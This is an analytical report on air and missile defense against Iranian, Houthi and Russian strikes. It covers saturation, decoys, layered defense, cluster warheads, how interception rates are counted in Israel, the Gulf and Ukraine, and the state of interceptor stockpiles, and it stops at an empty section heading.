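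Protection can also depend on reaching a threshold number of defenders. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders protecting one valuable asset. The asset's chance of survival changed sharply over a narrow range of defender numbers, and the position of that range depended on the assumed weapon effectiveness. A site owner who buys defenses a few at a time might therefore see little benefit for a long time, and planners who overestimate their weapons' effectiveness could end up just short of the threshold.

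#### Decoys and mixed attacks

Decoys use up both interceptors and time. Suppose the 50 weapons in our example arrive with 50 decoys that look like them. With 100 interceptors, the crew can fire only one at each object, and 10 real weapons get through instead of 2. If the crew also has time to engage only 40 objects, about 20 of them will be decoys, and the crew will never fire at about 30 of the real weapons.

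Spent missile parts can act as accidental decoys. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* explains that the warheads of Iran's ballistic missiles separate from the spent motors and fuel tanks, which follow them through space at the same speed. Interceptors such as Arrow-3 use infrared sensors to pick out the warhead, but Savelsberg writes that they do better if radars have already narrowed down the candidates. That sorting takes longer with more objects in flight, and longer still if a radar is missing.

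Crews can save interceptors by ignoring anything that looks like a decoy, but then they won't fire at a real warhead that they mistake for one. In Wilkening's model, it is safer to treat doubtful objects as warheads, even though this uses more interceptors.

Attackers can also mix weapon types. Breaking Defense reports that Iran sent ballistic missiles and drone swarms together so that the defenses couldn't stop everything. Suppose the 50 weapons are 40 drones with 50 kg warheads and 10 ballistic missiles with 500 kg warheads, and one battery has time for 40 engagements. If the crew uses all 40 on the drones, an average of 1.6 drones and all 10 missiles get through. If it saves 10 for the missiles, an average of 11.2 drones and 0.4 missiles get through. The expected total is 11.6 weapons either way, but saving engagements for the missiles cuts the expected weight of arriving warheads from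 about 5,100 kg to 760 kg. This is a strong argument for using cheaper weapons with their own sensors and crews against drones, so that the same radar doesn't have to handle both drones and missiles.

### Adding a layer

A second layer can relieve a saturated battery. Suppose an upper layer has time to fire one interceptor at each of 40 weapons in an attack of 50. It destroys 32, and the other 18 continue toward the station. A lower layer that fires two interceptors at each of those lets through 0.7 on average. The two layers together use 76 interceptors, while the single saturated battery used 80 and let through 11.6. The lower layer faces far fewer weapons and doesn't waste shots on those already destroyed.

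Wilkening calculates that two layers of defense that each stop 97 percent of warheads would together stop about 99.9 percent, enough for a 90 percent chance of destroying every warhead in an attack of 100. But this result holds only if the lower layer's chances don't depend on what happened in the upper one. Even a successful intercept by the upper layer can make the lower layer's task harder. DOT&E describes a test in which Patriot crews had to engage their targets amid debris from a THAAD intercept, although they succeeded.

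### When shots fail together

In February 2020, the US Army fired two PAC-3 interceptors at one ballistic missile target, using tracking data from THAAD. Both failed, which CSIS attributes to a software error that kept their seekers from looking for the target in the final seconds. A similar test that October succeeded. If they fail independently, two interceptors that each have a kill probability of 0.8 have only a 4 percent chance of both missing, but a shared fault can make both miss.

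Wilkening deals with this by separating the failures that affect every shot at a target from those that affect only one:

chance of destroying a weapon = P(track) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

P(track) is the chance that the defense detects the weapon, tracks it well enough, identifies it correctly and gets the data to the interceptors. If any of these steps fails, all n shots at that weapon fail or are never fired.

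With P(track) at 95 percent, two shots at each of 50 weapons let through 4.4 on average instead of 2. Unlimited interceptors would reduce that to 2.5, and the chance of stopping all 50 would still be below 8 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50, the defense would need to track and identify each weapon correctly at least 99.8 percent of the time, even with perfect interceptors. Beyond a certain point, it makes more sense to buy another radar than more interceptors.

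The formula still treats tracking failures as separate for each weapon, but in practice one fault can affect the whole attack. Patriot is vulnerable to this because one radar searches, tracks and guides for the entire battery. Suppose that radar has a 5 percent chance of being out of action for the whole raid. The average is again 4.4 leakers, but now about two weapons get through in 19 raids out of 20, and all 50 get through in the other one. Average leakage is therefore the same as for a defense whose tracking failures are separate, though only the defense with the shared radar exposes the site to total failure. In the same test that produced the debris, a Patriot radar developed a fault, and the operators restored it just in time to fire. In a real raid, they might have had only a minute or two.

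Layers can also share faults. Wilkening finds that two layers have an even chance of stopping all of 100 warheads only if failures common to both stay below about 0.1 percent. He adds that there are few ways to check this under realistic wartime conditions. Sharing radar data between layers improves warning and coordination, but it also lets a bad track or a wrong identification spread from one layer to the next.

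### Why cluster warheads have to be hit early

A cluster warhead opens in flight and scatters small bombs, 24 to 80 per Iranian missile according to Cicurel. Once it opens, the defense faces dozens of small targets instead of one large one, and its lower layers become far less useful.

*Iran Is Piercing Israel's Ballistic Missile Defenses* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that Iranian missiles released their bomblets about 7 km up when Iran first used them against Israel in 2025, and apparently higher in at least one later case. David's Sling interceptors reach about 15 km at most. A missile descending at 2 km per second falls from 15 km to 7 km in four to six seconds, depending on its angle, and the interceptor has to hit it in that time. A higher release leaves less time, and a release above 15 km leaves none. Hitting the missile lower down may not solve the problem either. Cicurel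 warns that the impact itself can scatter the bomblets.

This undoes much of the benefit of layers. In the two-layer example, 18 weapons got past the upper layer and the lower layer stopped nearly all of them. If those 18 were cluster missiles that had already released their bomblets, the lower layer would face at least 432 bomblets.

Defenders therefore depend on interceptors that work in space or near its edge, such as Arrow-3, the US Navy's SM-3 and THAAD, which are scarce and expensive. Crews probably can't tell a cluster warhead from an ordinary one before it opens, so they can't save these interceptors for the missiles that need them most. Altman and Trevithick quote David Shank, a retired US Army air defense commander, who recalled simulations of similar weapons in which the Army, which has 16 Patriot battalions, needed something like 48.

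Releasing bomblets at high altitude is less dangerous for a single site than for a city, though. If 80 bomblets fell evenly over a circle 16 km across, about the size Israeli authorities reported in 2025, there would be one for every 2.5 square kilometers. A site measuring 500 m by 500 m would be hit by an average of about 0.1 bomblets per missile. Savelsberg notes that cluster warheads usually open at an altitude of only 1 to 2 km. That keeps the bomblets closer together, but it also keeps the missile in one piece for longer, so the lower defense layers again have a chance to intercept it before it opens.

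### Concentrated fire

A large national defense can still fail to protect a single site. Suppose five sites each have a battery that can fire two interceptors at each of up to 40 weapons. If 100 weapons are spread evenly, each site faces 20, and an average of 4 get through in total. If all 100 go to one site, an average of 61.6 get through, and the other four batteries have nothing to shoot at.

Frank McKenzie, a former head of US Central Command, made the same point early in the 2026 war in JINSA's *Stopping Iran From Launching Missiles Should Be Priority*. He said that an attacker in Iran's position would want to fire 120 missiles at one air base, and that Iran had not been able to.

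Wilkening shows that each site needs only enough interceptors for the largest salvo the enemy can fire, which is limited by its number of launchers. The rest can wait in a central store, provided that trucks can deliver them within a day. This avoids the extreme expense of equipping every site to face the whole enemy arsenal. With four defended sites and an enemy able to launch a tenth of its missiles in a day, the defender needs 30 percent more interceptors than it would against an evenly spread attack. Destroying launchers reduces the extra number needed. The calculation works less well for drones, because a Shahed can take off from a rail on a pickup truck, so launchers hardly limit the size of a salvo.

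### Protecting some sites and leaving others

When interceptors are scarce, the defender can concentrate them on some sites and leave others undefended, which is called preferential defense. Suppose 10 weapons are heading for each of 10 equally valuable sites, and the defender has 100 interceptors in batteries that can cover all the sites. Firing one interceptor at each weapon gives each site an 11 percent chance of escaping untouched, so on average only about one site does. If the defender instead protects only five sites, firing two interceptors at each weapon heading for them, each of the five has a 66 percent chance, and on average 3.3 sites escape.

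The second plan lets through 52 weapons, compared with 20 for the first, but saves three times as many sites. Which plan is better depends on how damage adds up. If one hit puts a site out of action for months, as it might at a plant with a single critical building, preferential defense is clearly better. If every hit does about the same damage, spreading the interceptors is better. Most sites fall between these two cases, and owners can move theirs closer to the second by keeping spare parts and using separate buildings.

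Preferential defense also works best if the attacker doesn't know which sites the defender has chosen. Washburn (2005) studied the opposite case, in which each target has its own interceptors and the attacker can see how many. Even if the interceptors never miss, the attacker can "soak them up", or leave the strongest sites alone and attack the others. Batteries that cover several sites avoid part of this problem, because their crews can decide which sites to protect after they see where the weapons are going.

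A less painful way to choose targets is to ignore weapons that will land on empty ground. Armstrong (2026), in *How missile use has shaped the current war with Iran*, reports that less than a third of the rockets fired from Gaza in 2008, 2011 and 2014 were accurate enough to need interception. If only 17 of our 50 weapons threatened the power station, the crew could fire three interceptors at each, 51 in total, and expect 0.14 leakers. But Armstrong infers from the 2026 figures that almost all of Iran's missiles need interception. Maneuvering warheads also make the choice riskier, since one that seems headed for open desert may still turn toward the site.

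### What the model leaves out

The formulas count the weapons that get through but don't measure damage, and debris from a successful intercept can still start a fire. The model also keeps the kill probability constant. In a real war, it can fall when the attacker changes its flight paths or the crews tire, and rise when engineers fix a fault or crews learn how a new weapon behaves. The attacker can also target the battery itself, so its capacity may shrink during the raid.

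The model also covers only one attack, while a power station in a long war would face many. With three shots at each weapon, the station had a 67 percent chance of stopping everything in one night. Over ten such nights, the chance that nothing gets through would fall below 2 percent, and the crews would fire 1,500 interceptors.

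## Interception rates measured in Israel, the Gulf and Ukraine

A model starts from a known number of incoming weapons, but wartime figures come from governments, which use different methods to count how many weapons came and how many got through.

### Five leakage rates for one war

In June 2025 Iran fired missiles mostly at Israel. JINSA's *“Operation Rising Lion” Exposes Strain on U.S.-Israel Air Defenses* (2025) reports that American and Israeli crews intercepted 273 of the 322 missiles that threatened populated areas, bases or infrastructure, or 85 percent. The other 49 hit. *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*, by the Israeli research group Alma Center, puts the number of ballistic missiles launched at 525. JINSA's rate therefore leaves out about 200 missiles, which presumably failed on the way or were heading for open ground. Counting all 525 launches lowers the share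 that hit from 15 percent to 9 percent.

The leakage rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Alma counts 50 to 60 missiles that struck the "home front", or 10 to 11 percent of launches. ACLED, a nonprofit that records political violence from news reports and other public sources, found at least 36 direct hits outside open areas, about 7 percent of the launches Alma counted. The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* gives at least 31 impacts in populated areas from about 550 missiles, or just under 6 percent. Estimates of the leakage rate for this one war thus range from 6 to 15 percent, even if every count is accurate. A count of hits on populated areas would also omit a data center destroyed in open desert.

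Official statements can obscure which missiles an interception rate covers. The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* puts the rate at 86 percent of the ballistic missiles launched toward Israeli territory. Taken literally, that would be about 450 interceptions, far more than JINSA's count of 273. The ministry's rate is within about a percentage point of JINSA's, so the ministry probably also left out missiles that threatened nothing.

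Interception rates for drones depend on how the count treats those that nobody shot down. The ministry claims that Israel intercepted more than 99 percent of Iran's drones. Alma counts more than 1,000 launched, 982 intercepted and one that struck the home front. The rest fell before they reached Israel, so the 99 percent rate has to leave them out. Ukraine's air force, by contrast, adds drones that jamming throws off course to the ones it shoots down. A power station is spared either way, but the distinction matters when deciding how many interceptors to buy.

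### Israel in 2026

In the first two weeks of the 2026 war, 3 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas, according to Cicurel. From 13 to 22 March, the average was about 27 percent.

Much of the increase came from cluster warheads, which Iran had used only three times in June 2025 and now put on about half of its missiles. Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives the Israeli military's end-of-war count of 90 ballistic missile impacts, 64 of them from cluster missiles. If half the missiles had cluster warheads, a cluster missile was roughly two and a half times as likely as an ordinary one to be counted as an impact.

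ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) explains that some of those impacts were cluster attacks that Israeli crews deliberately let through, because the bomblets are less likely to hurt people in shelters. The Israeli military says no Israeli inside a protected space died in a cluster strike. The ninefold rise in the hit rate therefore exaggerates how much more dangerous the attacks became, at least for people who could reach a shelter.

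For a single industrial site, the other 26 impacts are probably more relevant, since most of a cluster missile's bomblets would land outside the fence. Those 26 were 4 to 5 percent of the missiles launched, depending on the source for the launch total. The military also recorded five major impact sites from heavy missiles.

Federico Borsari, a defense analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis, says in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) that some ordinary warheads got through as well as cluster warheads. He attributes this to better Iranian planning, with help from Russian intelligence, and suspects that Israeli interceptor shortages contributed. In late March, reports emerged that Israel was saving its Arrow interceptors and relying more on David's Sling and Iron Dome. Each of these factors would increase leakage, and the published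 figures don't separate their effects.

The final leakage rate is also uncertain, because reports based on Israeli military figures differ on how many missiles Iran launched. Israel Hayom gives about 550 and The New Arab about 650. With 90 impacts, the leakage rate is about 16 percent using the lower count and 14 percent using the higher one.

The military had earlier reported a 92 percent interception rate as of 27 March, with nine hits by single warheads and 30 by cluster missiles. At that rate, 39 hits imply that Iran had fired about 490 missiles by then. Another 51 impacts would then have come in the last 12 days of the war. If the launch total was 650, Iran fired about 160 missiles in that period and nearly a third of them hit. If it was 550, Iran fired only about 60 and 85 percent of them hit, which is hard to believe. Either the lower total omits some missiles or the two counts define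 a hit differently. In either case, the 92 percent figure was out of date by the ceasefire.

ACLED's own count for March is less favorable. About 15 percent of Iranian missile attacks killed or injured someone, and another 17 percent damaged property. One attack can include several missiles, and debris can cause damage after a successful interception, so these figures do not mean that a third of the missiles got through. But a count per attack is closer to what people experienced than an interception rate per missile.

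### The Gulf

Cicurel's interception rate of over 90 percent covers Israel, the Gulf states and US forces up to late March. His hit counts are consistent with that rate. He counts more than 180 hits from 3,770 drones (about 5 percent) and more than 90 hits from 1,560 ballistic missiles (about 6 percent).

Ships did much worse. Of 26 known projectiles fired at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, 14 (54 percent) hit. The true rate is probably lower, because projectiles that missed and fell into the sea may not have been counted. Still, Patriot and THAAD batteries on land could not protect every vessel, and the difference gives some idea of how often targets outside the defended areas are hit.

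#### What each government reports

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes how four Gulf states publish their figures.

- Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only interceptions, so nobody can calculate a rate from their numbers.
- Kuwait has reported both detections and interceptions since 6 March.
- The United Arab Emirates reported both until 9 March, and after that only detections.

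Early Emirati and Kuwaiti reports put interception rates at 80 to 90 percent. CSIS could not tell whether the governments were counting American interceptions as their own, but thought it likely because the rates were so high.

By 29 March, the UAE's air defenses had dealt with 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026) reported that by 4 May the totals were 549 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,260 drones, with 13 people killed and 227 injured. "Dealt with" is the defense ministry's phrase and doesn't mean "intercepted". On 4 May, the ministry said in the same sentence that it had dealt with 19 weapons and that the attack had injured three people.

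Regional totals are even harder to reconcile. On 10 June the secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 ballistic missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). But *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) counts only about 7,400 weapons launched at all countries by 10 April: 5,156 drones, 2,181 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles. A summary by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), published by Israel National News, lists 570 missiles and 765 drones fired at Israel. If those figures are right, about 6,100 weapons were fired at all other countries, fewer than the Gulf states say they intercepted. Iran fired at the Gulf again after the April ceasefire, which may account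 for part of the gap. The Gulf governments may also have counted more launches than Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues did.

Counts of ballistic missiles conflict. On 8 April General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces and their Gulf partners had intercepted 1,700. The Israeli military's figures add up to only about 1,400 launched, 550 at Israel and 850 at the Gulf states. JINSA's total of 2,181 makes Caine's number possible, but only if many of the 1,700 were heading for Israel. Any precise interception rate for ballistic missiles in the Gulf is a guess until someone reconciles these counts.

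#### Counting raids instead of weapons

ACLED records attacks as events, and its rates are far lower. By its count, defenders in the Gulf intercepted 46 percent of strikes in the first week of the war and over 70 percent in the fifth. Newsweek's *100 Days of Iran War* (2026), using ACLED's data for the whole region, reports that defenders had intercepted 878 of 1,726 Iranian strikes (51 percent) by 2 June.

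These figures can be compatible with a 90 percent interception rate per weapon, because one event may involve dozens of missiles and drones. If ten drones attack a refinery and each has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). A defense that stops 95 percent of drones would therefore completely stop only about 60 percent of such raids, and the rate per raid should matter more to the refinery's owner.

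ACLED attributes the Gulf's improvement to fewer attacks and more predictable targets. Israel's interception rate fell over the same weeks, even though Iran was firing far fewer missiles at it than on the first day. A smaller attack isn't necessarily easier to stop if the attacker also changes weapons.

#### Energy sites that Iran hit anyway

On 18 and 19 March Iran struck energy sites across the Gulf in retaliation for an Israeli attack on its South Pars gas field. A major strike on the Pearl gas-to-liquids plant at Ras Laffan in Qatar knocked out about 17 percent of the country's energy exports, according to ACLED. QatarEnergy's chief executive said the attacks had removed 17 percent of Qatar's liquefied natural gas capacity for up to five years. On 19 March a Greek-operated Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia intercepted two missiles aimed at oil infrastructure. Those two interceptions would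 outweigh a single hit at Ras Laffan in a tally that counts weapons equally, regardless of the damage they do.

Iran also attacked aluminum plants in Bahrain and the UAE late in the month. In the week before the ceasefire it struck a data center in Bahrain and, in Kuwait, the al-Ahmadi refinery and a plant that produces electricity and fresh water. Saudi Arabia faced about six drones a day in the first ten days of the war and about 29 a day from 10 to 16 March, mostly aimed at oil fields and export facilities.

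An AFP analysis of ACLED's data found that about 40 percent of strikes on energy infrastructure caused damage (Arab News, *Iran, Lebanon bore brunt of missiles and drones launched during war*, 2026). That figure covers every country in the war, including Iran, where American and Israeli aircraft had already destroyed much of the air defense. The share in the Gulf alone was probably lower.

#### After the spring ceasefire

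The later fighting produced fewer statistics but some serious failures. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reports that in July a ballistic missile got through air defenses in Jordan during a combined missile and drone attack and killed American troops.

Saudi Arabia's record against the Houthis looks much like the Gulf's record against Iran. *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026) cites an intelligence assessment of 252 successful interceptions in 278 attacks over five months, or 91 percent. The headline refers to missiles, but an "attack" could also be a raid with several weapons. Twenty-six attacks got through even though, at fewer than two attacks a day, saturation can't have been a constant problem.

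One successful attack can outweigh months of interceptions. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's international airport killed more than a dozen people and injured over 300, according to Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition intercepts, destroys 6 missiles, 3 drones across Saudi Arabia* (2026). Three days later the Saudi-led coalition announced nine interceptions. One was of a ballistic missile heading for Dhahran, which the coalition counted as a success although the debris fell in a residential area.

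### Ukraine

CSIS considers the interception rates of 80 to 90 percent reported in the Gulf similar to Ukraine's best, which Ukraine reaches only when it has enough interceptors. More recent rates can be much lower, as on 4 December 2026, when Ukraine stopped 62 percent of Russia's drones.

Jet drones are a likely reason. That night, 51 of the 71 drones were jets, and Ukraine stopped 44 of the 71. If it stopped 85 percent of the 20 slower drones, or 17, then it stopped only 27 of the 51 jets, or 53 percent. The air force didn't give separate results for the two types, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that interception rates measured against propeller-driven Shaheds may not apply to the newer jet models.

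A larger attack can also get more weapons through even when the interception rate is high. CSIS noted in March that Russia had routinely launched up to 700 missiles and drones in a day. If 10 percent of them got through, 70 would reach their targets, compared with 27 on 4 December.

Combining drones and missiles in one rate hides even more. Suppose Russia sends 60 drones and 10 ballistic missiles, and Ukraine stops 54 of the drones but only two of the missiles. The overall rate is 80 percent. But if each drone carries a 50 kg warhead and each missile a 500 kg warhead, about 4,300 kg of warheads get through, more than 90 percent of it on missiles. A power plant's managers would need the rate for each type of weapon.

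They would also need to know where the weapons landed. Ukraine's energy ministry counts attacks on the energy sector, 79 in one week of November, while the air force counts drones over the whole country. Dividing one by the other would not give a leakage rate for power plants, because an attack may involve several drones, and many drones were never aimed at the grid. The condition of the grid is better evidence of the damage leakage has done over several winters. The energy minister describes a system at its limit, which is worse than one would expect from an interception rate of 80 or 90 percent.

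### Why more weapons didn't get through

#### Strikes on launchers

American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran's missile launchers from the start. Israeli officials estimated that Iran had about 300 left on 3 March and 160 on 11 March. Estimates of the final share out of action range from about 60 percent (Israel Today) to 90 percent (INSS), but the INSS figure includes other "ballistic systems". The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Achievements in Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives 70 to 75 percent, including launchers that were only temporarily disabled, which Israeli aircraft therefore had to keep watching around the clock.

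Iranian missile fire fell from over 430 missiles on the first day to under 30 a day in the second week, a faster drop than in the number of launchers. So Iran probably wasn't using all the launchers it had left. CSIS suggests that strikes on leaders disrupted command, and that Iran may have been saving missiles and avoiding exposing its launchers. CSIS's first-week drone data support this, with 867 drones on 1 March but no more than 392 drones and missiles combined on any of the next seven days. Destroyed launchers can't explain that drop, because drones hardly depend on vulnerable launchers.

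For Israel, the reduced fire largely offset the rise in the share of missiles that hit. Iran launched 73 medium-range missiles at Israel on the first day, which would mean about two hits at the 3 percent hit rate of the early weeks. In mid-March Iran was launching about 10 a day, and the hit rate of 27 percent meant almost three hits a day. At that rate, 73 launches a day would have meant about 20 hits.

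Israel Hayom reports that Iran had planned several barrages a day, each with dozens of missiles. Its actual attacks were much smaller, averaging between three and four missiles and drones per wave across the more than 396 waves that INSS counted against Israel. The June 2025 war followed a similar pattern. JINSA estimates that Israel's opening strikes halved Iran's missile capabilities, and FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* notes that Iran never managed a salvo as large as the one it had fired in October 2024.

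Strikes on the ground do less to stop drones. Caine said that American forces had hit 800 drone storage sites and, with their partners, every factory that made Shaheds. Iran still launched 14 drones at Bahrain and Kuwait the next day.

#### Spread fire

Concentrating fire on one site can let more missiles through. In October 2024, Iran aimed most of its missiles at one air base, Nevatim, which took 32 of the 44 or 45 impacts in Israel. Only four missiles had reached the base six months earlier, in a more scattered attack. FPRI adds that Iran coordinated its October launches so closely that Israeli crews had no time to reload.

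The Times of Israel puts the interception rate in both 2024 attacks at around 90 percent. Iran is usually estimated to have launched about 200 missiles in October, so at that rate about 20 would have got through, but there were 45 impacts. The official rate must leave out many of the missiles that landed, perhaps because Israel chose not to defend against them. Missiles hit hangars at Nevatim air base but damaged no aircraft.

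The 2026 attacks on the Gulf fell most heavily on the UAE. CSIS found that the country faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles from 1 to 8 March, more than 200 a day and about 55 percent of the strikes it recorded in the Gulf. ACLED reports that the UAE also suffered the largest share of successful strikes. But the attacks were spread across many airports, ports and bases, and no site in the Gulf is known to have faced anything like the October 2024 attack on Nevatim.

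#### Distance and American help

Iranian drones have to fly more than 1,000 km to reach Israel, much of it over countries where fighter jets can attack them. In June 2025, only one of more than 1,000 drones hit the Israeli home front. In the first month of the 2026 war, when most of the drones went to the much closer Gulf states, about one in 20 hit something.

Israel is farther from its attacker than Ukraine is, and it has denser defenses. It also depended on outside help. JINSA reports that nearly 70 percent of the interceptors fired in June 2025 were American-made, from systems including THAAD and the Navy's Aegis ships. In 2026 the United States had even more forces in place before the fighting began. Ukraine has no comparable American force defending its skies.

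### How far to trust the official rates

There are good reasons to doubt these rates. The governments that publish them want to reassure their citizens and investors, and the UAE stopped publishing interception figures in the second week of the war. ACLED reports that authorities in the UAE and Qatar detained civilians for filming Iranian strikes and sharing the footage. Such detentions make it harder to count hits independently. Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using public images and videos, found that the UAE had understated the damage. Even for Israel, Borsari describes the official data as "fragmentary" and says a high-confidence assessment is difficult.

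One argument for trusting the figures is that a large failure would be hard to hide, since satellites photograph refineries and air bases and traders notice when gas shipments stop. The UAE's death toll, 13 from more than 2,800 weapons, is weaker evidence. A toll that low would be surprising if a third of the weapons had reached crowded cities, but many were aimed at industrial sites with few people nearby.

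CSIS's comparison with Ukraine offers limited support, because Ukraine's rates also come from its own military. ACLED's independent count is a better test. By 2 June it included 848 Iranian strikes with no recorded interception. If each strike was one weapon hitting a target, about 11 percent of the roughly 7,400 weapons JINSA had counted by 10 April would have got through. The true share could be higher, because some strikes surely involved several hits. It could also be lower, because other strikes landed in the sea or open desert and JINSA's total leaves out launches after 10 April.

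An overall rate of around 90 percent per weapon in the 2026 war is therefore plausible, though the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 85 percent from 95. A site would take three times as many hits at 85 percent as at 95. The sceptics have a stronger case about damage, because a government can report its interceptions accurately and still mislead if it says little about what the other weapons hit.

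The table groups the main figures by counting method, so rates are roughly comparable within a row but generally not across rows.

| What the rate measures | Figures | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Hits as a share of all ballistic missiles launched at Israel | June 2025: 10–11% (Alma Center); 2026: 14–16% (Israel Hayom and The New Arab) | Most of the 2026 hits were cluster missiles |
| Hits in populated areas as a share of ballistic missiles launched at Israel | June 2025: about 6% (The Times of Israel); first two weeks of the 2026 war: 3%; 13–22 March 2026: about 27% (Cicurel) | Leaves out bases and isolated sites |
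| Interceptions as a share of threatening ballistic missiles | June 2025: 85% (JINSA) and probably 86% (Israel's Ministry of Defense) | Leaves out about 200 missiles |
| Known hits as a share of launches across the region, to late March 2026 | Drones: about 5%; ballistic missiles: about 6% (from Cicurel's counts) | Sources disagree about how many missiles Iran launched |
| Share of recorded Iranian strikes intercepted | Gulf, week one: 46%; Gulf, week five: over 70% (ACLED); whole region to 2 June 2026: 51% (Newsweek) | One strike can involve many weapons |
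| Share of Houthi "attacks" on Saudi Arabia intercepted | Five months to November 2026: 91% (Harding) | Unclear whether an attack is one weapon or several |
| Share of drones shot down or jammed over Ukraine | 4 December 2026: 62% (Ukrainian air force) | One night, with mostly jet drones |

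## Interceptor stocks and how fast they can be replaced

How long a defense can keep stopping 90 percent of incoming weapons depends on the number of interceptors loaded on launchers, the number the country holds elsewhere in its stock, and the number factories deliver each year.

### Launchers, depots and factories

In a single raid, the loaded interceptors matter most. A Patriot battery holds at most 96 of the newest type. A THAAD battery holds 48, with eight on each of its six launchers, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study of US munitions. Warships can't reload at sea, so a destroyer that has emptied its launch cells must return to port.

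Over days and weeks, the national stock matters more:

days of defense = stock ÷ (weapons per day × shots per weapon)

Suppose a country has 400 interceptors, faces 20 ballistic missiles a day and fires two interceptors at each. It uses 40 a day, so its stock lasts 10 days.

New production hardly changes that. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, another CSIS study, reports that Lockheed Martin makes about 650 PAC-3 MSEs, the newest Patriot interceptor, a year for all its customers, or fewer than two a day. If our country received all of them, its stock would last about half a day longer, or a day and a half longer at the planned rate of 2,000 a year. A country therefore fights a short war with the interceptors it has at the start, plus whatever its allies send.

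### What the United States has left

The US stockpile is classified, and the most detailed public estimates come from CSIS. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, from late July 2026, estimated that the United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the Iran war and about 760 to 830 left, along with about 250 THAAD interceptors.

US forces used 55 percent of their Patriot interceptors in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, according to CSIS's first estimate, reported in ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). That is about 1,280 interceptors, or 33 a day, so each day of fighting used up about 18 days of Lockheed's output. Fighting between April and late July used another 10 percent of the prewar stock, while the number of THAAD interceptors stayed level.

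CSIS estimates that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors remain, a decline of 38 to 48 percent from the prewar level. This fits both Army Times, which gives a decline of 38 percent, and ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026), which reports that the stock has halved from 452.

The United States has about two-thirds of the 384 interceptors it would need to fill every launcher in its eight THAAD batteries once. For Patriot, 800 interceptors split evenly among the Army's 16 battalions would give each battalion 50, which is less than a full load for just one of its several batteries. The Army may also have up to 400 older PAC-2 interceptors, which CSIS doesn't count, but these are less useful against ballistic missiles.

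CSIS starts from the deliveries listed in Pentagon budget documents, assumes a shelf life of 20 years, takes off 5 percent for tests and training, and subtracts what US forces fired in combat or gave to Ukraine. Wartime use is the hardest to estimate, because CSIS has to infer it from Pentagon statements, Gulf governments' data and past practice. Park notes that the Navy's use of ship-launched interceptors was near the low end of CSIS's range, but a US official told ABC News that the July figures for Patriot and THAAD were roughly in line with estimated use. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had everything it needed but gave no numbers that contradicted CSIS's.

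News accounts were still repeating the July estimate in November. If US forces kept receiving half of Lockheed's output, they would have gained a little over 100 PAC-3 MSEs by early December, minus any they fired, so the Patriot stock is probably still below 1,000. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon has no "overarching plan" to monitor and replenish its depleted munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

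### The Gulf states and Israel

The Gulf states have their own stocks, and some of them seem to have used a larger share than the United States did. In March, Cicurel estimated how much of its Patriot stock each country had used after about three and a half weeks of war:

- Bahrain, 87 percent
- the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, about 75 percent each
- Qatar, about 40 percent

Saudi Arabia had used only about 10 percent of its interceptors of all types.

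These estimates depend on uncertain figures for prewar stocks and for how many interceptions American crews made. If Gulf governments claimed some American interceptions, as CSIS suspects, an estimate that credits them all to the host country understates its remaining stock. But CSIS also thinks Gulf crews may have fired Patriots at cheap drones in the first days, which would have used up interceptors faster than the missile counts suggest.

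Bahrain would have run out of interceptors in about four more days at its average pace up to then, and the UAE and Kuwait in about eight. The war went on for another two weeks, and the UAE reported dealing with 135 more ballistic missiles between 29 March and 4 May. Iran was firing far less by then than in the first days, so a projection from the average pace was too pessimistic. American batteries may also have taken over more of the defense.

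The uneven use is itself a problem because Bahrain could run out while Saudi Arabia still had most of its interceptors, and Iran could switch targets faster than governments could agree on transfers. Cicurel recommends that Gulf states with larger stocks help their neighbors.

Israel probably entered the war with its stocks still low from June 2025. It reportedly told Washington in March that it was running critically low on ballistic missile interceptors. American officials said they had expected this for months, but Israeli officials denied that stocks were low. Hours after the report appeared, the Israeli government approved 2.6 billion shekels in emergency defense purchases. Cicurel takes this as a sign that the shortage was serious, although a government at war might make such purchases anyway.

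Israel's decision to let some cluster bomblets through is better evidence, because Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged on 19 March that the aim was to save interceptors. Even a well-stocked defender might make that choice when most people are in shelters, but it endangers anyone outside them. By late March, cluster munitions had killed nine of the 24 civilians who had died in Israel from Iranian missile fire.

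### Why production is slow

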